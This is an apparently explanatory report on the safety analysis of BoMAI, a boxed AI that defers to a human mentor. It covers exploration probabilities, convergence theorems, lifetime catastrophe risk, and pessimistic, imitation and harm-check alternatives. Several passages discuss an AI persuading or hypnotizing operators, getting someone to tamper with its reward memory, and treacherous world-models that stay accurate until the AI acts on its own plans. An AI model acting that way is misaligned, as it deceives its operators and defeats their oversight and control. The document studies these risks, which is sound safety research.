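Such a model could lead only if its machine had at least as much prior weight as a plain predictor's, so its plausibility depends on the unresolved dispute about length. BoMAI's own actions would never show that the model was wrong. But if the mentor tried the original proposal even once, the operator would give it 0.9 instead of the 0 the model had predicted, and the model would lose much or all of its weight. The danger is therefore greatest for good answers that the mentor would never think to give.

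## What deferring to a human mentor protects against

BoMAI gets evidence about actions it would not choose itself only from the episodes that the mentor controls. How much this evidence can correct BoMAI's beliefs depends on how often the mentor takes over and what the mentor does.

### When the mentor takes over

BoMAI has beliefs about how its world works and how the mentor behaves. Its beliefs about the mentor consist of a list of possible policies, each with a weight. Cohen and colleagues assume that this list includes the mentor's actual policy, π^h.

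Before each episode, BoMAI calculates how much it would expect both sets of beliefs to change if the mentor took control. This quantity is the expected information gain, IG:

IG = expected value of Σ w(ν, π | after) · log₂[ w(ν, π | after) / w(ν, π | before) ]

For each pair of a world-model ν and a mentor policy π, the sum compares the pair's weight after the episode with its weight before. It is zero if no weight changes, and it grows as the weights change more. Because the outcome is unknown in advance, BoMAI averages the sum over all possible outcomes, using all its world-models rather than only the leading one.

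The chance that the mentor controls the episode is then:

exploration probability = min{1, η · IG}

The designers choose the constant η (eta). BoMAI makes one weighted random draw per episode to decide whether it or the mentor controls the whole episode. If the draw gives BoMAI control, the mentor can't step in partway through, even if the episode starts to go badly.

Suppose again that Model A has a weight of 0.75 and Model B has a weight of 0.25. A short answer has a 50 percent chance of earning a reward of 1 under Model A and a 90 percent chance under Model B. The only other possible reward is 0, each episode has one timestep, and BoMAI already knows that the mentor will write a short answer.

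| Reward | Probability according to BoMAI | Model A's weight afterward | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.055 bits |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.9375 | 0.177 bits |

The expected gain is 0.6 × 0.055 + 0.4 × 0.177, or about 0.104 bits. If η is 1, the mentor gets the episode about 10 percent of the time. If η is 10, η times the expected gain is just above 1, so the mentor is certain to get it.

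Now suppose BoMAI considers it equally likely that the mentor always writes short answers or always writes long ones. One episode with the mentor would reveal which, providing exactly 1 bit of information. Because the two models agree about long answers, the episode would also provide the 0.104 bits about rewards only if the mentor writes short ones. The expected gain rises to about 1.05 bits, 95 percent of which concerns the mentor's writing habits.

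BoMAI updates its beliefs about the world after every episode, but it updates its beliefs about the mentor only after episodes that the mentor controls. If it starts with little knowledge of the mentor, its exploration probability will therefore tend to stay high until it has watched the mentor for a while.

### Why a person does the exploring

In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a participant asked why BoMAI needs a person for exploration when many learning agents explore by themselves. Cohen replied that the smarter exploration methods he had considered were unsafe because of the agent's "insatiable curiosity". Such an agent would have to try killing everyone to make sure that this wasn't a strange way to get high reward.

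*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a general version of this claim. The theorem concerns strongly asymptotically optimal agents. In any environment a computer could simulate, such an agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best still possible from its current position. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it as long as no other agent could do better there.

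The theorem also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings nearly maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, with probability 1, any event that would show up in the agent's history either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible if, after some point, the agent no longer gets recognizable opportunities with even a small fixed chance of bringing it about.

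If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself whatever it does. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the second outcome incapacitation because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it became unable to harm itself. The theorem applies equally to harm to people, provided the agent's observations would reflect it.

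The proof shows that such an agent has to keep trying everything:

1. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action n times, and it has never led to anything good.
2. A computer could simulate an environment that matches the real one so far but gives maximal reward forever after one more try.
3. An agent that never tried again would do badly in that environment, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.
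4. The same argument applies after n + 1 tries, and so on without end.

If each try has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 tries is about 4 in 100,000, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on a great deal.

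The problem extends beyond this kind of optimality. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with formal performance guarantees essentially rely on trying all possible behaviors.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that gives up asymptotic optimality. AIXI, for example, may stop exploring once it decides that looking further isn't worth the reward it would give up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. Trying the uncertain action is worthwhile at the start. After it gives 0 at step 100, the agent puts the chance that it will ever give 1 at 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent chooses the certain 0.5.

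BoMAI avoids the theorem differently, because it only has to do as well as the mentor in the long run, and the mentor does not have to try everything. A mentor who would never test whether a disaster brings reward will not test it for BoMAI either.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter built Mentee, an agent that also defers to a mentor according to how much it expects to learn, and tested it on a simulated 10-by-10 grid containing traps and sources of reward. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor or any of three agents that explored for themselves, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 percent of steps.

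This is good evidence that a mentor can prevent accidents caused by exploration, but much weaker evidence about BoMAI's early episodes. Each square of the grid could hold only a few kinds of object, so Mentee's world-models could be wrong about where a trap was, but none could resemble a treacherous world-model. The mentor also knew about every trap in advance, which no mentor would in the real world.

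### How the mentor's role shrinks

An agent that always deferred to its mentor would trivially match the mentor's performance, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter note, but it would not be very useful because it could never do better and would save nobody any work.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter therefore prove that BoMAI's exploration probability goes to zero. They call this the Limited Exploration Theorem. If p_i is the exploration probability in episode i, then:

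expected value of Σ p_i² ≤ η · Ent(w) / (w(π^h) · w(μ))

Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior, which measures how uncertain BoMAI is before it has observed anything. The designers choose a prior whose entropy is finite. In the denominator are the prior weights of the mentor's actual policy and the true world-model. The proof uses the fact that a finite amount of uncertainty leaves only a finite amount to learn:

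1. The mentor controls episode i with probability p_i, and BoMAI then expects to gain IG. Its expected gain from the episode is therefore at least p_i × IG.
2. Since p_i is at most η × IG, IG is at least p_i/η. The expected gain is therefore at least p_i²/η.
3. BoMAI can't expect to gain more than Ent(w) in total, so by its own estimate, the sum of all the p_i² is at most η × Ent(w).
4. That estimate is an average over every combination of world and mentor that BoMAI considers possible. The real combination makes up only w(π^h) × w(μ) of the average, so the real sum may be larger than the estimate by a factor of up to 1/(w(π^h) × w(μ)).

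The last step makes the bound enormous. If both weights are 2^-1000 and the entropy is 1,000 bits, the bound is 1,000η × 2^2000. With η equal to 1, that is about 10^605, so the mentor could control all of the first 10^605 episodes without exceeding it. The theorem only requires a finite bound, but this one gives no information about any period that people could live through.

BoMAI's exploration schedule follows an earlier one for Inq, an agent that explores for itself. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) prove a similar bound for Inq, with only w(μ) in the denominator. BoMAI's bound also includes w(π^h) because BoMAI has to learn about the mentor.

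The mentor may be needed indefinitely even if the squared exploration probabilities have a finite sum. Suppose the exploration probability in episode i is 1/i. The squares add up to about 1.64, but the probabilities add up to infinity, so the expected number of mentor episodes is infinite. These episodes do become extremely rare, with about 14 expected in the first million episodes and about 21 in the first billion.

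The exploration probability also need not fall steadily. Cohen and colleagues write that their result "essentially" means the probability shrinks faster than 1/√i. That fairly describes the overall trend, but individual episodes can be exceptions. For example, the probability could be zero except in episodes 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The squares of these probabilities would still have a finite sum, yet the probability in episode 1,048,576 would be 1/20, about 50 times as high as 1/√i. If something surprising happens late in BoMAI's lifetime, the mentor may take over fairly often again for a while.

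The theorem sets an upper limit on the mentor's involvement. BoMAI does not carry out its own plans during the mentor's episodes, so a lower limit would be more useful to someone worried about early harm, particularly for the episodes in which the leading world-model is wrong.

The ceiling does help the designers show that BoMAI becomes competent without constant human help. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, BoMAI eventually earns at least about as much reward per episode as the mentor would. By then, its leading model accurately predicts what would happen within an episode if it acted as the mentor does or in its own way. If its own way would earn noticeably less, BoMAI would predict this and choose differently. People could then dismiss the mentor or share one among many copies of BoMAI. This would be useful because capable mentors can be "costly or impractical at scale",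 according to Plaut (2025) in *Learning When Not to Learn*.

### What the exploration rule does not cover

The exploration probability depends on how much BoMAI expects to learn, which may have little to do with how dangerous the situation is. In the example with short and long answers, BoMAI was likely to call on the mentor mainly because it did not know the mentor's writing habits.

The opposite case is more worrying. Suppose BoMAI gives one world-model a weight of 0.6 and another a weight of 0.4, and the two agree about everything the mentor might do. But the first predicts that a plan BoMAI is considering will earn a high reward, and the second predicts that it will end in disaster. An episode with the mentor would not change either model's weight, so if BoMAI has nothing left to learn about the mentor, the expected information gain is zero. BoMAI then carries out the plan with no chance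 that the mentor takes over. An agent that asked for help whenever it predicted possible harm might stop here, but BoMAI's rule doesn't measure harm.

BoMAI also uses its own beliefs to estimate how much it would learn, and those beliefs may be wrong. A confident agent expects to learn little, so it seldom calls on the mentor, even when its confidence is misplaced. Suppose Model A from the first example has a weight of 0.99, but Model B is true. The expected information gain falls from 0.104 bits to about 0.005 bits. With η equal to 1, the mentor would get only about one episode in 190.

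Whenever the draw gives BoMAI control of an episode, even the first, BoMAI acts on its leading model, however poor that model is. In the original example, with η equal to 1, BoMAI would control about 90 percent of episodes from the start, when it had learned almost nothing.

The designers could raise η so that the mentor controls more of the early episodes. The minimum exploration probability in Cohen and colleagues' formula is proportional to η and was about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ in the earlier example. An η of about 8 trillion would raise it to 1, so the mentor would control every episode in which the leading model was wrong by at least ten percentage points about some possible course of a mentor-led episode. But that example assumed that the truth's posterior weight never fell below 0.001. If its prior weight is 2^-2000, η would have to be at least 2^6000, and the mentor would probably never leave.

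Changing η does not affect what the mentor does when in control. A sensible mentor does not try to trick the operator into overwriting the computer's memory, so BoMAI cannot learn from the mentor's episodes whether this would bring reward, and those episodes provide no evidence against the memory-cell model. The mentor's restraint makes this kind of exploration safe, but it also leaves BoMAI without evidence about the most harmful actions.

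This matters because BoMAI is supposed to do things the mentor can't. Cohen and colleagues expect it to propose groundbreaking cancer research even if the mentor isn't particularly good at studying cancer. To do so, it has to predict the effects of actions the mentor has never taken, and its leading model may extrapolate badly.

The mentor might not recognize a dangerous plan even when shown it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter think that in many complex environments, mentors will avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, so they doubt that a mentor who vetoes risky actions would always be enough. They say Mentee explores safely but that there is "no guarantee of the agent's safety on the whole", since poor generalization could still lead it to destruction while it pursues reward. BoMAI's reliance on a mentor has the same limitation.

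### Letting the mentor go first

Cohen's idea of letting the mentor control the first E episodes outright would prevent BoMAI from acting on its own plans before it has learned anything, which is the worst risk of the random draw. It would also leave time to teach BoMAI that it gets no more reward once the door opens.

Cohen also expected a large enough E to outlast the period in which overly large world-models might lead. The reasoning behind Ville's inequality partly supports him when it is applied from the end of the opening instead of from the first episode. The chance that a larger model ever leads after that point is at most the combined weight of the larger models at that point, divided by the weight of μ. If the mentor's episodes have reduced this ratio to one in a thousand, the chance is at most 0.1 percent.

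But the mentor's episodes reduce the ratio only if the larger models predict them worse than μ does, and the memory-cell model's predictions are no worse. If the memory penalty is harsh enough that larger models probably never lead, the opening period adds little protection against them. It would help most when the penalty is mild and the larger models make visible mistakes.

Increasing E can't make the opening last past the accuracy date, because it also pushes that date back. The mentor chooses BoMAI's actions during the opening, so a model can be wrong about BoMAI's own plans without making any false predictions. These errors appear only once BoMAI begins to carry out those plans.

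Two false models, each starting 100 bits ahead of μ, show the difference. Model C mispredicts the operator's moods and loses 0.1 bits in every episode, whoever is in control. Model D is right about everything the mentor does but wrong about the plans BoMAI would choose for itself. It loses nothing during the opening and 20 bits each time BoMAI carries out one of those plans. The table compares each false model with μ alone and assumes BoMAI controls every episode after the opening.

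| Mentor-led episodes (E) | Episodes BoMAI plans with Model C | Episodes BoMAI plans with Model D | Episode after which Model D has lost its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 500 | 500 | 5 | 505 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 5 | 1,005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 5 | 1,000,005 |

An opening of 1,000 episodes prevents BoMAI from ever planning with Model C. But a longer opening only postpones the five episodes in which BoMAI plans with Model D. A treacherous world-model could behave like Model D by predicting correctly until the actions no longer looked like the mentor's.

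Cohen was more optimistic, expecting that with a large enough E, BoMAI's leading model would be benign the first time BoMAI controlled an episode, but might not be for a period afterward. The published assumptions don't establish this, because the Space Requirements Assumption does not apply to Model D, which mispredicts what happens after the opening. Model D could therefore be small and non-benign, and it could be the leading model in the first episode that BoMAI controls.

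Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare safe exploration to raising children. Parents try to make sure their children can recover from mistakes: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." By the time the children are on their own, they should know enough to tell which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

Children learn partly by acting for themselves while someone keeps the consequences small, but in a mentor-only opening BoMAI would only watch. To learn about its own plans before the stakes were high, it would have to control some episodes itself, perhaps with operators who had agreed not to act on anything they read in the room. Those episodes would test models like Model D, but they would be safe only if the operators kept to the agreement even after reading text that BoMAI had chosen because it expected the text to convince them.

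## Whether one early catastrophe defeats the guarantee

Suppose the operators break such an agreement, or never make one, and acting on BoMAI's text leads to a catastrophe in one of its first episodes. The catastrophe could not show that the Eventual Benignity Theorem is false, but it could make the theorem worthless to the people who live through it, depending on what they can still recover.

### Why a catastrophe would not refute the theorem

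In their proof, Cohen and colleagues define an outcome as an endless record of actions, observations and rewards. If a catastrophe killed everyone who could start another episode, the record would stop, perhaps after 40 episodes, so it couldn't be a counterexample to a theorem about endless records.

One could fill in the missing episodes by convention. The designers do this for world-models. If a model's machine stops reading actions, they treat it as predicting an empty observation and a reward of 0 from then on. If we treated the real world the same way, a ruined world would produce empty observations and rewards of 0 forever, and the theorem could hold even though nobody was running the agent.

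The theorem's probability of convergence may include histories in which a catastrophe ends the interaction first. Suppose β is small enough to give a 99 percent chance of convergence, but there is a 10 percent chance of such a catastrophe. The chance that BoMAI converges while people are still using it could then be as low as 89 percent.

The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. Cohen and colleagues note that all results in computer science assume this, but it matters more than usual for BoMAI, because an agent acting on the memory-cell model would try to get someone to tamper with the computer. Christiano argues that this model loses weight whenever the agent acts on it, but his argument holds only if the attempt at tampering fails.

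Suppose the attempt succeeds, and after the operator enters a reward of 0.2, a process outside the room overwrites the stored value with 1. If the memory-cell model assigned probability 0.9 to a stored value of 1 and the intended model assigned it 0.001, this observation would favor the memory-cell model by about 10 bits. BoMAI would have learned from experience that hijacking its reward works. This would not contradict the theorem, because one of its assumptions would no longer hold.

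Other catastrophes would leave both the computer and the operators' routine intact. BoMAI might persuade an operator to do something that ruins a country, and another operator might then start the next episode as usual. The theorem would still hold if this happened any finite number of times.

An event can also end the agent's history while perhaps harming nobody but the operator, for example if the room's safeguards blow up the installation. A replacement built from scratch would start again from its prior weights and go through its own early period.

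### The reward theorem has the same gap

The designers' theorem about BoMAI's competence is just as hard for a catastrophe to refute. In symbols, with probability 1:

lim inf (i → ∞) [ V_B(h) − V_M(h) ] ≥ 0

Here h is the history before episode i, V_B(h) is BoMAI's expected reward in that episode, and V_M(h) is the expected reward if the mentor took over for that episode. The formula means that, for any fixed amount, BoMAI falls short of the mentor by more than that amount in only finitely many episodes.

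In the journal version, Cohen and colleagues prove this by showing that the leading model's estimates of both rewards become accurate. If each estimate is off by at most 0.01, BoMAI's plan can earn at most 0.02 less than the mentor's way of acting, because BoMAI chose the plan with the highest estimated reward under that model. Both estimates start from the same history h, the one that actually happened.

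For example, suppose there is one reward per episode, and a mentor in control from the start would have earned 0.8 in every episode. BoMAI controls episode 3 and damages the project so badly that nobody can ever earn more than 0.1 per episode again. From then on BoMAI earns 0.1 and the mentor would too, so the difference is zero and the theorem holds. The theorem does not count the loss of 0.7 per episode, because that loss is measured against a history that never happened. If nobody is left to give rewards, both get 0 and the theorem still holds.

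A catastrophe might not reduce the rewards. If BoMAI had persuaded the operator to be generous, the operator could enter a reward of 1 in every episode while the damage outside continued.

### Traps

The ruined project is a trap, a situation an agent can't escape whatever it does. In the discussion under *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, one participant also described corrupt states, in which the advisor or the reward channel is no longer reliable. The operator who always enters a 1 has put BoMAI in such a state.

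An environment is ergodic, roughly, if the agent can always get back to situations it has left. In such an environment, an agent that behaves well after early mistakes can eventually match the average reward of an agent that never made them, so a guarantee about behavior in the limit is very useful. In an environment with traps, an agent may never recover from mistakes in its first episode, even if it behaves perfectly from the second onward.

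Cohen and colleagues present their exploration result as one way to explore safely in non-ergodic environments. This is reasonable for exploration, since a careful mentor avoids known traps. But BoMAI can still fall into a trap by following its own plans, and the reward theorem then compares it only with a mentor in the same trap.

A much stronger guarantee would be hard to prove without giving the agent more information. Suppose the agent faces two identical doors, one of which leads to a trap. If the agent has no clue which is which, then however it chooses, the trap could be placed so that the agent has at least a 50 percent chance of falling in. Learning doesn't help, because the first evidence arrives after the choice is final. A mentor can help only if the mentor knows which door is safe.

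How much this matters depends on how common traps are. One participant in the same discussion suggested assuming that a sensible policy never strays too far from the best course of action, measured by how long it would take to return to it. Someone objected that this is usually impossible in the real world. The participant replied that "most superficially reasonable actions" have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption might hold approximately.

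That is probably true of the actions people ordinarily consider, but it is less reassuring for BoMAI, which searches an enormous number of possible texts for the one its leading model rates highest. If that model wrongly ties reward to events outside the room, the search may favor a text because its effects would be hard to undo.

### From a chance per episode to a lifetime risk

A small risk in each episode adds up. If each of 100 episodes carries an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Even if the risk is zero in every later episode, so that the agent is safe in the limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the first 100 is about 63 percent.

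The risk might instead fall from the start. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in episode i is 0.1/i². It is 10 percent in the first episode, 2.5 percent in the second and 0.1 percent in the tenth. If the world could carry on after each catastrophe, the expected number over an infinite lifetime would be:

0.1 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 0.1 × π²/6 ≈ 0.16

The Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that if the expected number of catastrophes is finite, then with probability 1 only finitely many happen. The chance of at least one is still about 16 percent.

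The table compares several invented patterns of risk, all with independent episodes.

| Chance of catastrophe in episode i | Do catastrophes eventually stop? | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million for 100 episodes, then zero | Yes | 0.01 percent |
| 0.1/i² forever | Yes | 16 percent |
| 1 percent for 100 episodes, then zero | Yes | 63 percent |
| 1 percent for 10,000 episodes, then zero | Yes | Almost 100 percent |
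| 0.1/i forever | No | 100 percent |

A guarantee that catastrophes eventually stop is therefore compatible with almost any lifetime risk. But the last row shows why such a guarantee is still worth having. The risk there shrinks toward zero, but so slowly that a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. If people plan to run an agent indefinitely, its risk must fall fast enough for the total to be finite, so lifetime safety requires safety in the limit.

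BoMAI's theorem offers only partial protection against catastrophe. It limits lapses to a finite number of episodes, but an agent with a benign leading model might still do harm by persuading the operator of something.

When the risk in episode i is 0.1/i², the first ten episodes account for about 94 percent of the expected catastrophes, and the risk over all later episodes is just under 1 percent. If the risk falls because BoMAI has seen more episodes, letting the mentor control the first ten would remove nearly all of it. But if the risk falls only as BoMAI tests its own plans, as the threat from Model D did, the mentor's episodes would postpone the 16 percent risk without reducing it.

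Assuming independence may overstate the risk. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that BoMAI's leading model would cause a catastrophe within the first 100 episodes, and a 99 percent chance that it is harmless. If the same model leads throughout, the total risk over those episodes is 1 percent. BoMAI may keep one leading model for a long time, so the risks in different episodes are probably linked to some extent. But each new leading model brings a new risk, and BoMAI would probably go through many of them. Nobody has estimated the actual figures.

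### What hardware errors rule out

Cohen's cosmic ray example in *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* shows that random hardware errors keep any learning agent's lifetime risk above zero. But this risk can be extremely small. Suppose each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping during an episode, independently of the others, and a disaster requires 100 particular bits to flip in the same episode. The probability of disaster is then 10^-900 per episode. Over 10^20 episodes, far more than anyone could run, the total probability is still at most 10^-880.

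One commenter argued similarly, without numbers, that an event possible at every moment can still be unlikely ever to happen, because there is only finite time in the universe for it to occur. The commenter also expected that an agent with more experience would need more false data to change its mind, so the required errors would become less likely as it learned. Cohen explained that he had meant only that the chance of unsafe behavior is greater than zero, and edited the post to make this clear. He also described extremely unlucky cosmic rays as "a risk I'm willing to take".

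A fairer demand is for a small, stated probability:

P(a catastrophe in any episode) ≤ δ

Designers could meet this demand by dividing δ among the episodes. If the risks in all the episodes add up to at most δ, the lifetime risk is at most δ, whether or not the episodes are independent. Suppose δ is one in a million. If the agent runs for a billion equally risky episodes, a risk of 10^-15 in each is low enough. If the risk in episode i is c/i², c can be at most about 6 × 10^-7.

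The small probability of failure in the Eventual Benignity Theorem is the probability that BoMAI never converges. The theorem therefore puts no limit on the probability that BoMAI causes a catastrophe before it converges.

### Whether people could repair the damage

Even without a bound on the probability of failure, the designers could argue that an early failure would be small enough to repair. The room gives this argument some support, because in each episode BoMAI can print only a limited number of texts, each of limited length, and it can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room.

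In the design Cohen described under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the operator takes little more than clothes into the glass box, so a long computer program could leave only if the operator memorized it. This makes it harder for BoMAI to release harmful software, but a persuasive idea can be short enough to remember. The limit also makes BoMAI less useful, and one participant who worried about hidden code in its output thought an agent unable to output complex code would be mostly useless.

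Cohen and colleagues argue that when a failure is not dangerous, people can "tinker until it works", as they do with current AI systems. Suppose BoMAI convinces an operator that a faulty solution works, and people later discover the fault. A team that now understands the problem better evaluates a new proposal, and in the next episode asks BoMAI for the best argument that the proposal will fail. If BoMAI convinces them that the proposal is bad, they will be even better at judging later ones.

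Cohen applied the same approach to the possibility that BoMAI might hypnotize the operator. Designers could divide the room in half and have a second operator watch the first for signs of hypnosis. The second operator's only power would be to end the episode. If this change didn't work, the designers could try another. He thought the chance to keep trying mattered more than how much any one change improved the odds.

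Dai objected that repeated attempts also make catastrophic manipulation more likely. Suppose BoMAI could manipulate operators in 20 ways, all equally likely, and one of them is catastrophic. If the designers abandon BoMAI after the first manipulation, the risk is 5 percent. If they only block each method after BoMAI uses it and then try again, the risk over ten manipulations is 50 percent.

Cohen wasn't convinced, again because nothing would select for a catastrophic result. If only one method in a million were catastrophic, ten manipulations would carry a risk of about one in 100,000. The two did not resolve the disagreement.

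In the reply, Cohen assumes that BoMAI is not trying to change anything outside the room. Cohen and colleagues make the same assumption in the paper, where they discuss tinkering only after proving that BoMAI becomes unambitious in the limit. They conclude that it is safe to look for solutions to the other problems because BoMAI is unambitious, and they exclude existentially dangerous failures from the argument. Before convergence, nobody knows whether BoMAI is unambitious, so the possibility of tinkering doesn't show that an early failure would be minor.

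To rely on repairs during that period, the designers would need an upper limit on the harm a single episode could do and a reason to think people could recover from that much harm. They would also need to know how quickly people would notice a failure. One commenter imagined BoMAI recommending wind farms that killed so many birds that pests multiplied. People might take years to trace such damage to BoMAI's advice, and at one episode per hour, BoMAI would complete nearly 9,000 more episodes in the first year.

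The repairs would have to prevent more than the failure people had already seen. Some might also delay convergence. Adding a second operator changes only the room, so BoMAI could continue with its existing history, although it would have to learn the new arrangement. Changing β changes the weights of all its world-models and might give a different one the highest weight.

Finally, the people in charge would have to remain willing to make repairs. If a bad but very persuasive idea spread from the operator to others, as Dai feared, the people who could stop BoMAI might no longer believe anything had gone wrong.

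## Guarantees that cover every episode, and what they cost

Designers who do not want to rely on repairs could look for a lifetime guarantee, which limits the probability of harm in every episode, starting with the first. Researchers, including two of BoMAI's designers, have proved guarantees of roughly this kind for other agents.

Most of these agents keep a set of plausible hypotheses and act only in ways that look acceptable under all of them, whereas BoMAI plans with only its leading world-model.

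### Acting only when the plausible hypotheses agree

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a "pessimistic" agent. It has world-models and posterior weights like BoMAI's, but no sealed room and no episodes. It counts all its future rewards, discounting later ones. At each timestep, it takes the highest-weighted world-models until they together hold more than a chosen share of the total weight, such as 95 percent. It rates each policy by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and it prefers the policy with the highest rating.

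In an earlier example, BoMAI carried out a plan that its leading model rated highly, even though a model with 40 percent of the weight predicted disaster. The pessimistic agent would consider both models and rate the plan at 0. If the mentor's usual approach earned 0.7 under both, the agent would use that approach itself, without asking anyone.

The agent asks the mentor to act when the mentor might do much better than the agent's own worst case. To decide, it draws one world-model and one possible mentor policy at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates what the mentor would earn. It asks the mentor to act if this exceeds the rating of its own best policy by more than a random positive margin, or if that rating is 0.

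In the next example, BoMAI would probably act and the pessimistic agent would ask. There are two possible answers and two world-models, and a reward of 0 stands for a disaster.

| World-model | Weight | Reward for answer 1 | Reward for answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.002 | 0 | 0.9 |

Suppose both agents already know that the mentor would give answer 1. BoMAI would expect to learn only about 0.02 bits from watching, so with η equal to 1 it would hand over the episode about 2 percent of the time. Otherwise it would follow model A and give answer 1 itself. A pessimistic agent that covers 99.9 percent of the weight must include model B. Each answer then has a worst case of 0, so the agent always asks the mentor. If the mentor gives answer 1 and earns 0.9, that rules out model B, and the agent can then give answer 1 itself. If model B is true, the mentor causes the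 disaster, which the agent's guarantee does not cover.

An imitator avoids world-models because it only has to predict what a person would do. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) give each possible policy of a human demonstrator a weight and keep a set of plausible ones. The imitator's probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act. Suppose one plausible policy gives answer 1 with probability 0.7 and answer 2 with probability 0.3, while another uses 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator then gives answer 1 with probability 0.4 and answer 2 with probability 0.3, and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.3.

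In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) gives an agent hypotheses that each describe both the environment and a human advisor. She assumes that the advisor never enters a trap, so no action the advisor might take leads into one. The agent discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. At regular intervals, it draws a hypothesis at random and starts following the best policy for it. But it takes an action itself only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take that action in the same state. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act.

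*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check on the actions of any agent. The check uses a set of plausible theories, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. It blocks the action if the highest of these probabilities is above a limit.

### Why the protection can start at the first step

The set protects people only while it contains the truth. For the imitator and the harm check, a hypothesis belongs to the set if it has at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and an α of 0.15, the set contains only the first two. By the same martingale argument that limits how often large world-models can lead BoMAI:

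P(the truth ever leaves the set) ≤ α / w(truth)

Here w(truth) is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If w(truth) is 0.001 and α is 0.00001, there is at most a 1 percent chance that the true hypothesis is ever excluded. This result holds from the first step and does not require the agent's beliefs to converge.

This means the harm check has at least a 99 percent probability of never underestimating an action's danger. Bengio and colleagues also analyze a check that uses a single theory, the one with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. When observations are independent and follow fixed probabilities, that check is reliable from some step N onward, but the result does not give N. BoMAI's guarantee has a similar limitation because i₀ is unknown.

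Small risks add up, so a limit on each action does not by itself limit the risk over a lifetime. To keep the total risk below 1 percent over a million actions, designers could allow a 0.5 percent chance that the truth leaves the set and block any action whose estimated risk exceeds 5 in a billion.

Because the imitator uses the lowest probability, it never chooses an action that the demonstrator would never take, as long as the demonstrator's real policy is in the set. The combined system can still make other actions somewhat more likely. In the example above, if the first policy is the real one, answer 2 occurs with probability 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.39, instead of 0.3. In general, the combined system takes any action at most 1 + θ times as often as the demonstrator would, where θ is the probability of asking at that step. A treacherous hypothesis also has limited power, because adding one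 while the real policy is in the set can only lower the imitator's own action probabilities and make it ask more.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the pessimistic agent probably never causes an "unprecedented" event, meaning one that has not happened before. Their proof works as follows for an event E, such as the first time a text from the agent leads someone to overwrite the computer's memory:

1. Consider a doomsday model that matches the true world-model until E happens and predicts a reward of 0 forever afterward.
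2. As long as E has not happened, the two models make the same predictions, so evidence cannot lower the doomsday model's weight relative to the truth.
3. If the agent's set includes the doomsday model, any policy that would cause E immediately has a rating of 0.
4. The agent therefore chooses something else, or asks the mentor if every policy has a rating of 0.

BoMAI's memory-cell model is dangerous because evidence cannot separate it from the intended model. Here the same fact protects people, because the doomsday model never fades while its warning still matters. The guarantee is:

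P(the agent is the first to cause E) ≤ u / w(doomsday model)

Here u is the share of weight that the agent's set may leave out, and w is again the prior weight. The designers do not have to describe E to the agent or even think of it in advance. But their list of world-models must include both the truth and the doomsday model, so a program must be able to recognize E within the list's time and memory limits. They also need a mentor who will not cause E.

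Kosoy's guarantee limits regret, the difference between the expected reward of the best possible policy and that of the agent when both begin at the start. An early fall into a trap therefore counts in full, unlike in BoMAI's reward theorem. If the planning horizon is long enough, the average regret is at most:

C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

N is the number of hypotheses and A is the number of actions. The advisor takes one of the best actions with probability greater than ε in every state. The discount factor γ sets the horizon at roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The term t measures the loss from mistakes that do not lead to traps, and C is a constant. If the bound is 0.01 and an early trap would take away half of the possible reward, the chance of falling into such a trap is at most about 2 percent.

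### The price of a very large set

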